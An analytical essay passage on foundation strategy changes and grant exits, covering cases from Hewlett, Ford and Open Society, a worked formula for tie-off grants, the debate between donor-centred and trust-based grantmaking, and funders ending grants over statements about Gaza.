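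By then Hewlett had a new president, a new director overseeing the programme and a new programme officer. William Dietel, a former president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, suspected that the new president mattered more than the research (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Hewlett Ends Effort to Get Donors to Make Dispassionate Choices on Giving*, 2014). Some evidence supports his view. As late as 2012, Hewlett's previous president, Paul Brest, called Charity Navigator's project to rate charities' results "the most important work being done in the nonprofit sector", according to Charity Navigator's chief executive (Hudson Institute). But Brest admitted after the closure that the initiative had no measurable effect on its goal, so he might have closed it too.

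Hewlett gave its grantees a long time to adjust. In November 2014, GiveWell received a final grant of $200,000 over 26 months, according to a copy of the grant record at LittleSis. The grant was close to GiveWell's usual $100,000 a year and lasted until early 2017, more than three years after Hewlett's decision. In March 2015, GuideStar received $800,000 over 24 months (Hewlett Foundation's *GuideStar*).

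In *Thoughts on the end of Hewlett's Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative*, GiveWell praised the exit but disputed the reasoning. It thought that closing the initiative might have been right, but that the 10 percent target had always been unrealistic. GiveWell estimated that the donations it would eventually influence could justify the whole $12 million. It was hardly neutral and still hoped for money from Hewlett, though that hope also gave it a reason to be polite about the decision. Hewlett's programme officer agreed that the target may have been unrealistic but replied that the foundation had seen no sign of progress towards it.

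### Ford begins a reset

On October 22, 2026, the Ford Foundation announced its biggest change of strategy since 2015. Heather Gerken, a constitutional lawyer who had been president for less than a year, wants to spend more on protecting democracy. *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers* (Pollard, 2026) lists seven new programmes, including democratic governance, trustworthy information and racial justice. Ford expects to make about $700 million in grants in 2027 (Lake, 2026, *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015*).

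Ford is probably not using the reset to back away from controversial work, since it is moving towards work that the Trump administration is likely to dislike. But existing grantees don't yet know who will lose money, because Ford will release details of the programmes throughout 2027. For example, none of the seven programmes has climate in its name, though Gerken argues that protecting the climate depends on a working democracy. A climate group might reasonably take that to mean either that its funding will continue or that it will end.

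In November Ford promised to make at least half of its grantmaking multiyear operating support (Ford Foundation). This should help the grantees it keeps, but it could make the reset harsher for others. If Ford gives longer and larger grants without increasing its budget, it will have to fund fewer organisations.

### What becomes of the grantees

Some grantees close. The magazine *Pacific Standard* depended on one publishing company and its owner's foundation for most of its $3.5 million budget. In August 2019 the owner shut the foundation because the company needed the money for its main business. The magazine announced its closure on August 7 and had shut down by August 16, according to Inside Philanthropy. Its editor said the funder had repeatedly assured staff of a long-term commitment.

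More often, grantees shrink. In *Nonprofits Fighting Gender Violence Have Struggled Since Losing Buffetts' Funding* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2022), Judy Harris Kluger and Emily Hirsch of Sanctuary for Families, a New York group that helps survivors of violence, described losing NoVo's money. NoVo had been Sanctuary's largest foundation supporter by far for more than ten years. Sanctuary cut staff and froze posts in its work with trafficking survivors. A Chicago group narrowly avoided layoffs but was still leaving posts empty two years later. Kluger and Hirsch were appealing for new donors, so they had reason to emphasise the damage, but they also named several new sources of money for women and girls.

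Others find a more generous funder. The Legal Action Center, which works on drug policy and criminal justice, lost about $350,000 a year from Open Society, or 5 percent of its budget. The next year MacKenzie Scott, a billionaire donor, gave it $8 million, nearly 23 years' worth of its Open Society funding. Its president was the only nonprofit leader the Times quoted by name in its article on the reset, and Inside Philanthropy suggests that this may be how Scott noticed the group. Grantees that got no press coverage may have had less luck finding a new funder.

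Mergers are harder to trace to a strategy reset. GuideStar merged with the Foundation Center to form Candid in 2019, about two years after its last Hewlett grant ended, but it had many other reasons to merge.

Losing even a modest sum can badly hurt a small field. *Global LGBTQ+ orgs lose out in Open Society's restructuring* (Igoe, 2024) reports that Open Society had given an average of $7.2 million a year to LGBTQ+ groups outside the United States, about 8 percent of those groups' total funding. Alli Jernow of the Arcus Foundation, another funder, praised parts of the exit but said small organisations would not survive. She saw nobody replacing Open Society's support for sex workers' rights.

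These examples come mostly from grantees that reporters found or that wanted publicity. The survey by Behrens and Gordillo is more systematic but tiny. In 2018 they invited 273 members of Independent Sector, an American nonprofit association, to describe their experience of foundation exits. Of the 26 that completed the survey, 18 had lost money because a foundation left or changed strategy. Nearly 80 percent reported harm, and more than 60 percent cut or ended programmes, although only a third had considered themselves dependent on the funder.

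One grantee that had been funded for eight or nine years got less than three months' notice that its support would end. One of its staff said that losing the grant "probably actually cost us more than we actually received". Foundations most often reported giving two or three years' notice, while grantees more often remembered a year or less. Both could be right, because the grantees were not necessarily describing the same foundations.

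Behrens and Gordillo acknowledge that organisations with bad experiences may have been more eager to answer. Their survey could also understate the harm, because nonprofits that had closed could not reply. It also can't show how many of the grantees would have cut programmes anyway. Researchers could learn much more by using tax forms to compare the income and staff of every grantee in a closed programme over five years with those of similar groups that kept their funding.

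### When is a reset worth the damage?

A foundation with a fixed budget has to end existing work to fund anything new. Malloch-Brown said that Open Society had been "much better at adding things than closing things", and it ended up with about 40 programmes. Protecting every existing grantee would also be unfair to people whom a new programme could help more. They have no grant to lose and usually don't know that they could have been helped, so they can't complain. Even Jernow accepted that every foundation has the right to change its strategy.

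The objection to resets is that much of a grant's value appears late. New organisations have to train staff and earn people's trust before they achieve much, and a reset may come just as this work begins to produce results. Dietel pointed out that some of philanthropy's greatest achievements "took decades". Jernow warned that foundations "can't dip in and out of issues", because they need experienced activists who are ready when an opportunity comes. Grantees who expect frequent resets will also have less reason to hire permanent staff or start long projects.

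How much better a new programme must be to justify replacing an old one depends on how long the foundation will fund it. Suppose an established programme does $15 million worth of good a year, and the foundation considers replacing it with one that costs the same but takes two years to build. Over the next five years, the old programme would do $75 million worth of good. The new one would have only three productive years, so it would need to do $25 million worth a year to match that, two-thirds more than the old one. If the foundation planned to fund it for ten years, the new programme would need to be only 25 percent better.

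This assumes the old work stops completely. If other funders kept a third of it going without giving up anything valuable, the new programme would need to be only about 11 percent better over five years. A foundation that provides 5 percent of a grantee's budget can therefore justify leaving for a modestly better programme, while one that dominates a field, as NoVo did, needs a much better alternative.

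Foundations may also overestimate a new programme because they have not yet seen its disappointments, as they have with the old one. Open Society made a similar mistake in Central Europe. It gave its local foundations plenty of warning and money to become independent, and several survived. But it began leaving Hungary in 2010, believing that democracy there was secure. Viktor Orbán returned to power that year and began to undermine democracy.

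The case for letting foundations change course is convincing, but it does not justify frequent changes. Hewlett waited eight years before changing course and had evidence that its initiative was failing. Open Society had good reasons to simplify its programmes in 2021, but it replaced the new structure two years later. It therefore put grantees through a reset without giving the new strategy time to work.

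## What a funder owes a grantee it leaves

A foundation with good reasons to leave a grantee still has to decide how much warning and money to give it. In a responsible exit, the funder plans its departure to limit the harm to grantees and their field, by giving notice, making tie-off grants and helping grantees find other funding. Most writing on exits explains how to do this and assumes that funders should. That assumption needs an argument, because a foundation usually has no legal obligation to renew a grant, and money it spends on leaving one grantee can't help another.

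### The argument for a duty

1. The funder led the grantee to expect continued support, through what it said or how it behaved.
2. The grantee reasonably relied on that expectation, for example by hiring permanent staff.
3. Losing the money suddenly would harm the grantee and the people it serves, and the funder could prevent much of that harm at a modest cost.
4. Anyone who leads others to rely on them should prevent such harm when they withdraw.
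5. The funder therefore owes the grantee notice and some help in adjusting.

The principle in step 4 is familiar from private life. An uncle pays his niece's university fees for two years and tells her not to worry about the third. If he then decides to stop, he should warn her before she enrols again, but he doesn't have to pay for her doctorate.

Funders differ greatly in how much they encourage grantees to rely on continued funding. *Learning to leave well* (May, Winslow and Martens, 2025) reviews exits by Porticus, a philanthropic organisation that funds education and other causes. Grantees and Porticus's own programme managers had understood its education strategy as a commitment to ten-year programmes. In 2022 Porticus changed the strategy and decided to close ten of its 17 education programmes, along with five groups of grants that had not yet become programmes. According to Inside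 Philanthropy, the Kataly Foundation tells grantees that their first grant will be the largest and may be the only one. A grantee given that warning would have little reason to blame Kataly if it hired staff on the assumption that the funding would continue indefinitely.

Grantees Kibbe interviewed advised others to accept that even their most loyal supporter may leave, and to avoid depending on a few funders. This is good advice, but some grantees can't follow it. In one exit she studied, the foundation had created nearly all the grantees in the portfolio. Another funder said its prominence in a field had made it harder to attract other donors. Kibbe concludes that a funder's responsibility grows with how central it is to the work, how much it gives and how long it stays. A foundation that founds an organisation and pays most of its bills for ten years therefore owes it much more than a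 foundation that funds a single application.

### Don't grants have end dates?

A grantee that signs a two-year agreement knows when the payments will stop, and it could have asked for a longer commitment. A funder might therefore say that the grantee made its own mistake if it relied on funding beyond the second year.

The grant agreement usually settles what the grantee can demand in court, but not what it should have expected, because the funder's staff may have told it something else. An end date also becomes less informative each time a funder renews. By the fifth grant in a row, the grantee has seen four end dates pass without losing any money. In the survey by Behrens and Gordillo, 53 percent of foundations said they had communicated their exit in the grant agreement, but only 6 percent of nonprofits remembered this. The answers may concern different exits, but the gap suggests that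 funders shouldn't rely on the agreement to inform grantees of an exit.

A better objection is that such a duty penalizes generosity, because a foundation that supports a group for ten years takes on an obligation it would have avoided by always refusing. If long support creates expensive obligations, some funders may prefer short grants. But the obligation comes from the group's expectation of further support, which a funder can easily limit by saying each year how long its support is likely to last.

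### Calculating a tie-off grant

Suppose a grantee spends $2 million a year and gets 60 percent of it from one funder. It has enough reserves to cover four months of spending and needs 12 months to replace the funder's money. If the funder stops without warning, the grantee loses $1.2 million over those 12 months. Its reserves cover about $667,000, so it needs a tie-off grant of about $533,000.

The general formula is

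T = M × (s × (r − n) − b)

where T is the tie-off grant, M is monthly spending, s is the funder's share of the budget, r is the number of months needed to replace the money, n is the months of notice before payments stop, and b is the months of reserves. If T is negative, the grantee can manage without a tie-off grant.

| Assumption | Tie-off grant needed |
|---|---|
| Original example, with no notice | $533,000 |
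| Three months' notice | $233,000 |
| Six months' notice | None |
| Replacement money arrives evenly over the 12 months | None |
| Replacing the money takes 18 months | $1,133,000 |
| Grantee keeps two months of reserves | $867,000 |

Each month of notice saves $100,000 if the grantee starts fundraising at once. Notice costs the funder very little if it comes while an existing grant is still running, so a funder that can't afford a tie-off grant can do much of the same good by deciding earlier.

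The $533,000 is a bare minimum, because it leaves the grantee with no reserves at the end of the year. The formula also gives less to grantees that have saved more. The same grantee would get $1.2 million if it had no reserves and nothing if it had eight months' worth, so grantees that expected funders to use the formula would have less reason to save. Letting every grantee keep two months of reserves would only partly solve this problem.

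Some funders nevertheless give more to the grantees they expect to suffer most. Laila Bell of the Skillman Foundation in Detroit described one such exit to Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, in March 2026. Skillman reduced its grants over three years and gave more to small and grassroots groups. It also gave grantees separate money for planning and fundraising, because nonprofits often spend flexible grants on the people they serve and neglect their own finances. Giving extra to a vulnerable group seems fair when it is poor because it is small or has only ever had short grants, but less fair when it has spent carelessly.

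A funder can also attach conditions to a final grant that help strong grantees but hurt weak ones. Atlantic Philanthropies often provided more than half the funding for programmes in its offices around the world. Atlantic's *Funding's Not Forever, But Foundations Must Help Grantees Manage Transitions* calls losing this money "a very steep cliff". Some of its final grants required grantees to raise matching money. A matching requirement gives other donors a reason to contribute, but a grantee that can't find other donors may lose the final grant when it most needs it.

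### Could the money do more good elsewhere?

The funder could give the $533,000 to a new grantee instead. Kibbe found that final grants delayed or displaced other opportunities, and one foundation cut every department's budget by 25 percent to pay for them.

Whether a tie-off grant is a good use of money depends on how much it raises the grantee's chance of survival. Suppose rebuilding the grantee after it closed would cost $1.5 million, including recruitment, training and the years of earning people's trust. If the grant raises the chance of survival from 30 to 80 percent, the expected saving is $750,000, which is more than the grant costs. If it raises the chance only from 60 to 80 percent, the expected saving is $300,000, and a good new grant would probably achieve more.

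In the second case the funder may still owe something. The uncle can't excuse himself by saying that the money for his niece's fees would save more lives at a malaria charity, because he told her not to worry. But the funder owes its grantee only help in adjusting, which it can give even if the grantee closes. If survival is unlikely or not worth the cost, the funder could pay for an orderly closure, including a few months' wages and the transfer of clients to another organisation.

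The objection barely applies to giving notice. If a foundation decides in March to stop paying a grantee in December, keeping the decision secret until November doesn't help its new grantees.

### Advice on leaving well

Guides for funders have given similar advice for almost twenty years. GrantCraft's *The Effective Exit* (2007) treats exits as a normal part of grantmaking and has chapters on clear communication, strengthening grantees and finding them new funders. It reproduces a checklist from the New York Foundation, whose staff ask whether their grant is becoming a smaller part of the grantee's budget. According to Kibbe, Petrovich's 2011 study *Exiting Responsibly*, funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, argued that a carefully planned exit helps preserve what earlier grants achieved.

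The most recent framework comes from Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2025), in *When Shift Happens*. They set out seven elements of a responsible exit, which they summarised in *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (2026):

1. On entering a field, tell grantees why you are there and what would make you leave.
2. Write an exit plan with a timeline, and work out which grantees it will hurt most.
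3. Communicate clearly and often, and listen to the replies.
4. Build fair relationships with grantees early, and recognise the power you have over them.
5. Help grantees become able to continue without you, and reduce funding over at least a year where possible.
6. Involve programme, finance, communications and evaluation staff, so that they all work to the same plan.
7. Record what happened and share the lessons.

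The MacArthur Foundation's *Ending*, a set of questions for its staff, ties the length of an exit to the damage it could do. MacArthur may end a strategy with about a year's notice if grantees will not face "catastrophic disruption". Otherwise it may take two to three years to leave, or two to five if it wants to secure the work's results. Staff must identify grantees that MacArthur has supported for ten years or more and consider the risks to grantees, partners, the field and MacArthur's reputation. They also plan what to tell grantees, partners and the public.

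Everyone giving this advice says funders should plan early, explain themselves clearly and try to leave the work able to continue. Funders seem to find the planning hardest. Nearly everyone Kibbe interviewed recommended planning the exit before making the first grant, but virtually none of the funders had done it. One foundation's staff learned of an exit about three weeks before a conference where they would meet all the grantees.

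It is less clear how early an undecided funder should speak. Bell and colleagues point out that telling grantees too early can cause needless stress, while waiting too long leaves them unable to plan. Grantees in Kibbe's study preferred to hear that a review was under way even if nobody knew the result. *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* (Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman, 2017) reports a useful rule from the Mott Foundation that a funder may say "yes", "no" or "we don't know", but never "maybe". "Maybe" sounds like encouragement. An interviewee in *Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy* (Le Cornu, Gruby and colleagues, 2023) had a friend whose major funder kept saying "maybe, maybe, maybe" until she was "essentially desperate". A funder that says "we don't know" should also give a date by which it will know.

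Help with fundraising often disappoints. One funder told Kibbe that it had hired fundraising consultants for the grantees it was leaving, but didn't think any grantee had benefited. Another had more success when it brought in new donors itself. This suggests that a foundation president may help a grantee more by spending an afternoon calling other presidents than by funding a training course.

### Who supplied the evidence

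Most of what we know about exits comes from funders describing themselves.

| Study | Who took part | Connection to funders |
|---|---|---|
| Kibbe | 19 people from foundations, grantees, intermediaries and consultancies | Kibbe worked for a foundation |
| Cao Yu and colleagues | 30 leaders from 17 foundations | The California Endowment commissioned the research |
| Behrens and Gordillo | 17 foundations and 26 nonprofits | A foundation commissioned the survey |
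| Le Cornu and colleagues | 47 people with experience of 36 ocean-conservation foundations | Two foundations paid for the research, and their staff took part |
| May and colleagues | Porticus staff, grantees and outside experts, on 15 exits | Porticus commissioned the review |
| Bell and colleagues | Foundation staff and nonprofit leaders | All three researchers worked for foundations |

The California Endowment wanted to prepare for the end of its ten-year health initiative. Cao Yu and colleagues concluded that a good exit can leave both the foundation and its grantees stronger. But only a few of the people they interviewed had seen an exit from this kind of work through to the end, and none represented a grantee.

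Le Cornu and colleagues drew 52 recommended practices from their interviews and a workshop with 41 people, and they acknowledge that these reflect only donors' views. Some donors barely recognised that they had exited. One said that supporting groups for a year or two and then stopping "wasn't really an exit per se", though the groups may have seen it as one.

In Behrens and Gordillo's survey, foundations and nonprofits gave very different accounts of exits. Sixty-four percent of the foundations had a formal exit plan, and nearly 90 percent of those said nonprofits had contributed to it, but none of the nonprofits said a foundation had included them in planning. Sixty-four percent of foundations said they had helped strengthen grantees during the exit, while 6 percent of nonprofits said foundations had done so. Many foundations judged their exit a success simply because they had a plan.

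These gaps probably have several causes. Foundations that have thought carefully about exits may be more willing to answer a survey about them, and a foundation may count as consultation a phone call that the grantee remembers as an announcement. On transparency, though, foundations rated themselves lower than nonprofits did. Fewer than half of foundations said they had been transparent about the process, while nearly three-quarters of nonprofits said the foundation had been.

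Even the studies that include grantees can't show which practices work best, because hardly anyone measures what happens later. In *Heading for the Exit?* (Bissell, Jarvis and Christel, 2021), staff and a former member of funding organisations say they haven't seen funders return even a year after leaving a field to assess the effects. May and colleagues found that Porticus's extra grants and long notice made people more confident that the results would last, but this doesn't show that the results did last. The case for notice and tie-off money doesn't depend much on this research, since a simple budget shows why they help, but the case for a cross-departmental exit team is much weaker.

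### Controversy and misconduct

The advice mostly assumes the funder has changed its plans, though GrantCraft's guide has a chapter on special cases "when the exit isn't normal", and Bissell and colleagues recommend separate procedures for exits over poor performance. In Behrens and Gordillo's survey, nonprofits that lost funding for reasons other than a change of strategy or a foundation's closure rated their funders lower on fair treatment and responsiveness. Only four nonprofits were in this group, but funders may well take less care when they are unhappy with a grantee.

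The whole argument for a duty still applies when the grantee is merely controversial. It relied on the funder as reasonably as a popular grantee would have, and its staff need their salaries just as much. It may even need more help, because other funders will hesitate to replace the money. If replacing it takes 18 months instead of 12, the grantee in the example needs $1.13 million. The duty is weaker if the grantee changed its work after the funder committed. For example, a food bank that starts campaigning about a foreign war can't assume that a hunger charity will fund the campaign.

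A funder leaving a controversial grantee may worry that a tie-off grant will prolong the association it wants to end. It could make a single payment when it announces its departure instead of paying instalments over a year. If even that would seriously damage its other grants, it could announce its decision well before the current grant expires and rely mainly on the notice to give the grantee time to find other funding. Leaving immediately without a final payment is hard to justify unless the law forbids further payments.

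Proven misconduct changes more of what a funder owes. A funder invites a grantee to rely on its support on the understanding that the grantee will be honest, so a director who steals from the charity has no claim to notice or a final grant. Employees and clients who knew nothing about the theft still have a claim. The funder should hear the grantee's side and pay costs the grantee honestly incurred under the agreement. It shouldn't give unrestricted money to the people responsible, but it could give some or all of the $533,000 to another organisation that will take over the clients and hire the staff.

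A funder that leaves a grantee should ordinarily introduce it to other funders, but it has no such duty while the wrongdoers remain in charge. An introduction would mislead the other funders unless the departing funder also told them what it knew.

### Should a funder give its reasons publicly?

A funder should nearly always tell the grantee why it is leaving. Candid's *Communicating Clearly With Grantees*, drawn from the GrantCraft guide, says grantees want to know why the money is ending, when it will end and whether they can hope for more. Kataly's director, Nwamaka Agbo, told Inside Philanthropy that organisations easily blame themselves when a foundation won't explain. A grantee also can't fix a problem it hasn't been told about. The main exception is information that would identify a complainant.

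Whether to explain the exit publicly is a separate decision. If the funder is leaving because its plans have changed, a public explanation protects the grantee. Some programme staff told Bissell and colleagues that another funder's exit might lead their own bosses to question the work. Saying clearly that the exit has nothing to do with performance can help prevent this "domino effect", in which other funders withdraw because they misunderstand the first exit. Grantees should hear before the public does. Before MacArthur announced that it was leaving Mexico, its staff met or called 80 organisations.

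When a foundation publicly explains why it left some grantees, it can reveal which others it suspects of misconduct. Suppose it leaves ten grantees, eight because of a new strategy and two because it suspects misconduct. If it explains nothing, an outsider who knows these numbers will think each grantee has a 20 percent chance of being under suspicion. If it publicly clears the eight, that outsider will know which two it suspects, although it has proved nothing against them. A foundation that explains some of its exits needs to decide in advance what to say about the rest. For each remaining grantee, it could say that it has given the grantee its reasons and has made no finding of wrongdoing, as long as both statements are true.

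Once an investigation has established misconduct, the funder should publish the finding. Other funders need to know before they send money, and a precise account of who did what can protect employees who weren't involved. The funder should leave out gossip about matters the investigation didn't cover.

Exits over controversy are the hardest case. If the foundation says it is leaving because of a grantee's views, it may encourage critics to approach the grantee's other funders. Claiming to have a new strategy instead would be a lie, and Komen's changing explanations show how badly that can go. The best compromise is to tell the grantee the real reason and let it choose whether the foundation publishes that reason or only announces that the grant will end. Either way, the foundation must not give reporters a false reason.

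The foundation can also publish an honest account of what the grantee achieved. One grantee quoted in Candid's *What Grantees Wish Grantmakers Knew about Exiting* found it helpful to show new funders such a report on a former funder's website. The report costs almost nothing to publish, and a foundation that no longer agrees with a grantee can still confirm, for example, that the grantee ran a good clinic.

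## Donor-centred and trust-based grantmaking

Whether a funder stays with a controversial grantee depends partly on whose judgment it thinks should govern the grant. In donor-centred grantmaking, the donor decides what to fund and on what terms, according to its own aims and judgment. In trust-based grantmaking, the funder gives long, unrestricted grants and leaves most decisions to the grantee. Suppose a foundation gives a youth club $50,000 a year to teach chess, and the club's director concludes that the children need breakfast more. A donor-centred foundation would expect her to ask before spending the money on food, while a trust-based one would let her decide and might learn of the change only later.

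### Who holds each view

The Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, defends donor control and supports state laws to protect donors' intentions. Its *Donor Intent Watch* says that foundations should respect grantees and consult the people they want to help, but that boards have legal responsibilities they "cannot – and should not" fully share with others.

The main advocate of the opposing view is the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project, which a small group of funders launched in 2020. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *What is Trust-Based Philanthropy?* lists six practices:

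- Give multiyear, unrestricted funding.
- Do the homework on grantees.
- Streamline paperwork.
- Be transparent and responsive.
- Ask for feedback and act on it.
- Offer support beyond money.

Many funders adopt only some of these practices. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Next Hurdle for Trust-Based Philanthropy* reported that only about a third of the project's own members made most of their grants both multiyear and unrestricted.

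In strategic philanthropy, the funder sets goals, chooses grants that should advance them and measures progress. Paul Brest, the former Hewlett president, wanted funders and grantees to have "clear goals, strategies based on sound theories of change", and good ways to assess progress (quoted in Scanlon 2013, *Notes on the Limitations of Strategic Philanthropy*). Hewlett's attempt to influence 10 percent of individual giving followed this approach. A donor-centred funder need not be strategic and might support an opera house simply because the donor loved opera. A trust-based funder can also measure results, but it lets grantees help choose the goals.

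Susan Berresford, a former president of the Ford Foundation, warned that strategic funders could turn applicants into contractors who pursue the foundation's ideas instead of their own. She said that half of the results she was proudest of at Ford came from ideas outsiders brought to it. Scanlon, who sat on the Public Welfare Foundation's board for forty years, recalls that it funded the first hospice in the United States because an unplanned opportunity came along. These examples show that outsiders can have excellent ideas, but not how often such grants work, because people remember successes better than failures.

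The disagreement has reached a court in Arkansas. Four trustees of the Winthrop Rockefeller Foundation, including the founder's daughter-in-law, sued six new board members and the former president. They argue that trust-based grantmaking violates the founder's intent and object that leaders of grantee organisations helped choose the new president. According to the Roundtable, the court twice refused to block the appointments but had not tried the case on its merits. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *Trust-Based Blog* responded that one lawsuit was not a referendum on a legal and widely adopted practice.

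### The case for donor control

1. A donor may choose which lawful causes to support, and no particular charity has a right to the money.
2. The donor, or the board that takes over from the donor, has to answer for how grantees use it.
3. Money given to an organisation can help it do everything it does, including things the donor opposes.
4. Refusing to pay for something does not stop others from doing it.
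5. The donor may therefore withhold money from a grantee whose conduct or views it opposes.

The claim about choice is convincing for new grants. Tax exemption gives the public an interest in seeing that the money goes to charity, but it doesn't entitle any one charity to a grant. The claim is weaker once the foundation has promised a payment and the grantee has hired people.

A board's duty to account for its money also doesn't require it to agree with everything a grantee believes. The board can check that a food bank bought food without asking what the manager thinks about foreign policy. Refusing a grant doesn't directly silence anyone, but a group that can't replace the money may have to either stop voicing its opinions or lay off staff.

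### The case for trusting grantees

1. Grantees know their work, and the people they serve, better than funders do.
2. The people who know the work best will usually make the best decisions about it.
3. Grantees with insecure money hide problems, because admitting them could cost the next grant.
4. A funder that doesn't hear about problems can't help to solve them.
5. Funders should therefore give long, unrestricted grants and leave most decisions to grantees.

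The youth club's director probably knows whether the children are hungry. But she knows much less about whether a clinic across town could do more good with the $50,000, and she has an obvious interest in the club getting the money. Her knowledge is a good reason to let her decide how the club spends its money, but not whether the club should get it.

The claim about hidden problems fits what nonprofit leaders told the Center for Effective Philanthropy about their honesty with funders. But plentiful money can also let problems continue, as it did at the Central Asia Institute. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project answers that its approach does not mean "unconditional trust" and that funders should still expect accountability. This is sensible, but it leaves open what a funder should do when it no longer trusts a grantee.

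### Is a funder responsible for everything a grantee says?

On a broad view of responsibility, a funder shares the blame for everything a grantee says and does, while on a narrow view it is responsible only for what it paid for. Three examples involving Larkfield, the invented research group, show where these views differ.

Suppose Larkfield's main funder provides 35 percent of its $1.7 million budget as general operating support, and Larkfield spends $20,000 on a campaign that the funder opposes. Even if we count only the funder's share of the budget, it paid for about $7,000 of the campaign. It also chose to let Larkfield decide how to spend the grant, so it can't claim that it had no part in the campaign.

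If the same funder gives $600,000 for a housing study instead, it may still be helping to fund the campaign, although the narrow view seems to clear it of any responsibility. If Larkfield had planned to spend $100,000 of its own money on the study, the grant frees that amount for other things, including the campaign. The grant frees nothing if Larkfield would never have done the study without it. Restricting a grant therefore separates the funder from a grantee's other activities only if the grantee would not otherwise have spent its own money on the project.

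Finally, Larkfield's director might post a political opinion on her personal account. The post costs nothing and she would presumably have written it without the grant, so the funder did not make it possible. The funder might still treat the post as evidence about her work. If the director of a refugee charity wrote that refugees from one country deserved to drown, a funder would have good reason to doubt that the charity would treat them well, but her opinion about income tax would not raise that doubt.

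A foundation run by Prince Harry and Meghan Markle faced a similar choice. In 2023 and 2024, it paid the Muslim Women's Coalition in Milwaukee to run a sewing circle where Afghan evacuees could also support one another. The Daily Beast's *Prince Harry and Meghan’s Foundation Cuts Grant to Women’s Sewing Circle* reported that the foundation then cut the funding because of the organiser's views on Israel and Palestine. Unless those views affected how she treated the women, only the broad view, or fear for the foundation's reputation, could justify ending the funding.

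The most defensible position is that a funder shares responsibility for what its money makes possible, and that it may otherwise count a grantee's statement against them only if the statement reveals something about the work. A funder can still decline to renew a grant because it finds the grantee's opinions repugnant, but it should admit that this is its reason.

### The disputes over Gaza

On October 7, 2023, a Hamas-led attack on Israel killed more than 1,200 people. Israel's military response in Gaza had killed more than 50,000 Palestinians by April 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Single Instagram Post Cost One Nonprofit a Quarter of Its* (2025). Many American groups working on domestic issues made statements supporting Palestinians, and some lost grants. Jewish Currents, a left-wing magazine strongly critical of Israel, documents several of these cases in its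 investigation *Defunding Dissent* (2024).

| Funder and grantee | What the grantee said | What the funder did |
|---|---|---|
| Weinberg Foundation and CASA, an immigrants' rights group in Maryland | Condemned Hamas's attack but supported the Palestinian "struggle for decolonization" | Withdrew an approved payment of $150,000 |
| Sigrid Rausing Trust and a group it did not name | Called the October 7 attack a "quality operation" | Cancelled the grant |
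| Piper Fund and Mass Liberation Arizona, a prison abolition group | Called the attack "a necessary step to secure Palestine's freedom" | Dropped an offer of new money, according to the group |
| Morningstar Foundation and the DC Abortion Fund | Called the war a genocide | Ended its support, which had been $30,000 in 2023 |
| Schusterman Family Philanthropies and ARC–Southeast, an abortion fund | Called Israel an "apartheid regime" | Paid the last $325,000 of a grant, then ended its support |
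| Wellspring Philanthropic Fund and 18 Million Rising, an Asian American group | Described Palestinians as "rising up against Israeli settler colonial violence" | Reclaimed $250,000 in 2025 |

The Weinberg Foundation had supported CASA for 16 years. It objected to a line about "historically colonized nations" reclaiming their land, which it considered antisemitic for denying that Jews are indigenous to Israel. It promised in its *Foundation Letter to CASA de Maryland* to give the $150,000 to another group serving refugees and asylum seekers in Maryland. CASA apologised two days after the withdrawal, according to Maryland Matters' *CASA issues long-awaited apology for prior statements on Gaza conflict*. CASA's director denied that the lost money had prompted the apology and said he had been consulting partners before apologising (WTOP's *CASA of Maryland pledges to work to repair damage after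 flawed message* (2023)). Not all other funders followed Weinberg. The Ford Foundation's *Casa de Maryland* shows a $400,000 grant approved in March 2024 and another $250,000 added in October 2025.

The Sigrid Rausing Trust, a British human rights funder, said two grantees had broken a contract that barred them from glorifying violence. It also withdrew invitations to apply for further funding from three organisations. One of these had affirmed the right of oppressed peoples "to self-determine their resistance", which the trust's *Statement* treats as condoning atrocities. That phrase is much more ambiguous than praise for the Hamas attack. Civil Society's *Foundation defends cancelling grants to organisations ‘glorifying’ Hamas attack* (2024) pointed out that the trust's published code of conduct did not specifically mention the terms the trust was enforcing.

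Schusterman's motive is disputed. Its spokesperson said it had decided long before October 2023 to stop funding individual abortion funds, and that its total giving for abortion access had increased. But ARC–Southeast said a sympathetic employee had warned that the group's statement put its funding at risk, and that Schusterman had sent the last payment through a third party. A Schusterman co-president had also said in 2021 that the foundation would not fund groups that "delegitimize Israel". The change of strategy may have been real, but the statement probably made Schusterman more likely to stop funding ARC–Southeast.

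Some funders defended their right to stop funding grantees. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Recent Article on Nonprofits’ Gaza Statements Draws Ire* (2024), Andres Spokoiny, head of the Jewish Funders Network, wrote that most donors objected to eliminationist language, not to criticism of Israeli policy. He gave the example of "from the river to the sea", which he took to imply the end of Israel and probably the killing of its people. He also complained that groups with missions unrelated to Israel spent time on the war and then expected funders to "shut up and write a check". Rabbi Ellen Flax, a former philanthropy consultant, argued that nobody would be surprised if a funder dropped a grantee for a racist or homophobic statement.

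Flax is right that funders should treat antisemitism like other bigotry, but the two sides disagree about which statements are antisemitic. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Are Taking a Stance on Gaza* (2024) reports that more than 180 people signed an open letter by Jewish donors and philanthropy professionals that rejected treating any criticism of Israel's policies as antisemitic. Many grantees also denied that they had strayed from their missions. ARC–Southeast, for example, thought a commitment to safe pregnancy and parenthood applied in Gaza too.

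The narrow and broad views of responsibility lead to different verdicts here. Even on the narrow view, a human rights funder can leave a grantee that praises the killing of civilians, because such praise casts doubt on the grantee's commitment to human rights. Calling a war a genocide reveals much less about whether an abortion fund will help its callers, so only the broad view can justify Morningstar's exit. The Ford Foundation took something close to the narrow view. According to Jewish Currents, a Ford official told one grantee not to use Ford's money to promote a boycott of Israel. Ford said it did not fund boycotts on any issue but respected grantees' right to speak. Another grantee, however, reportedly had to leave its work on Palestinian solidarity out of its proposals and reports to Ford.

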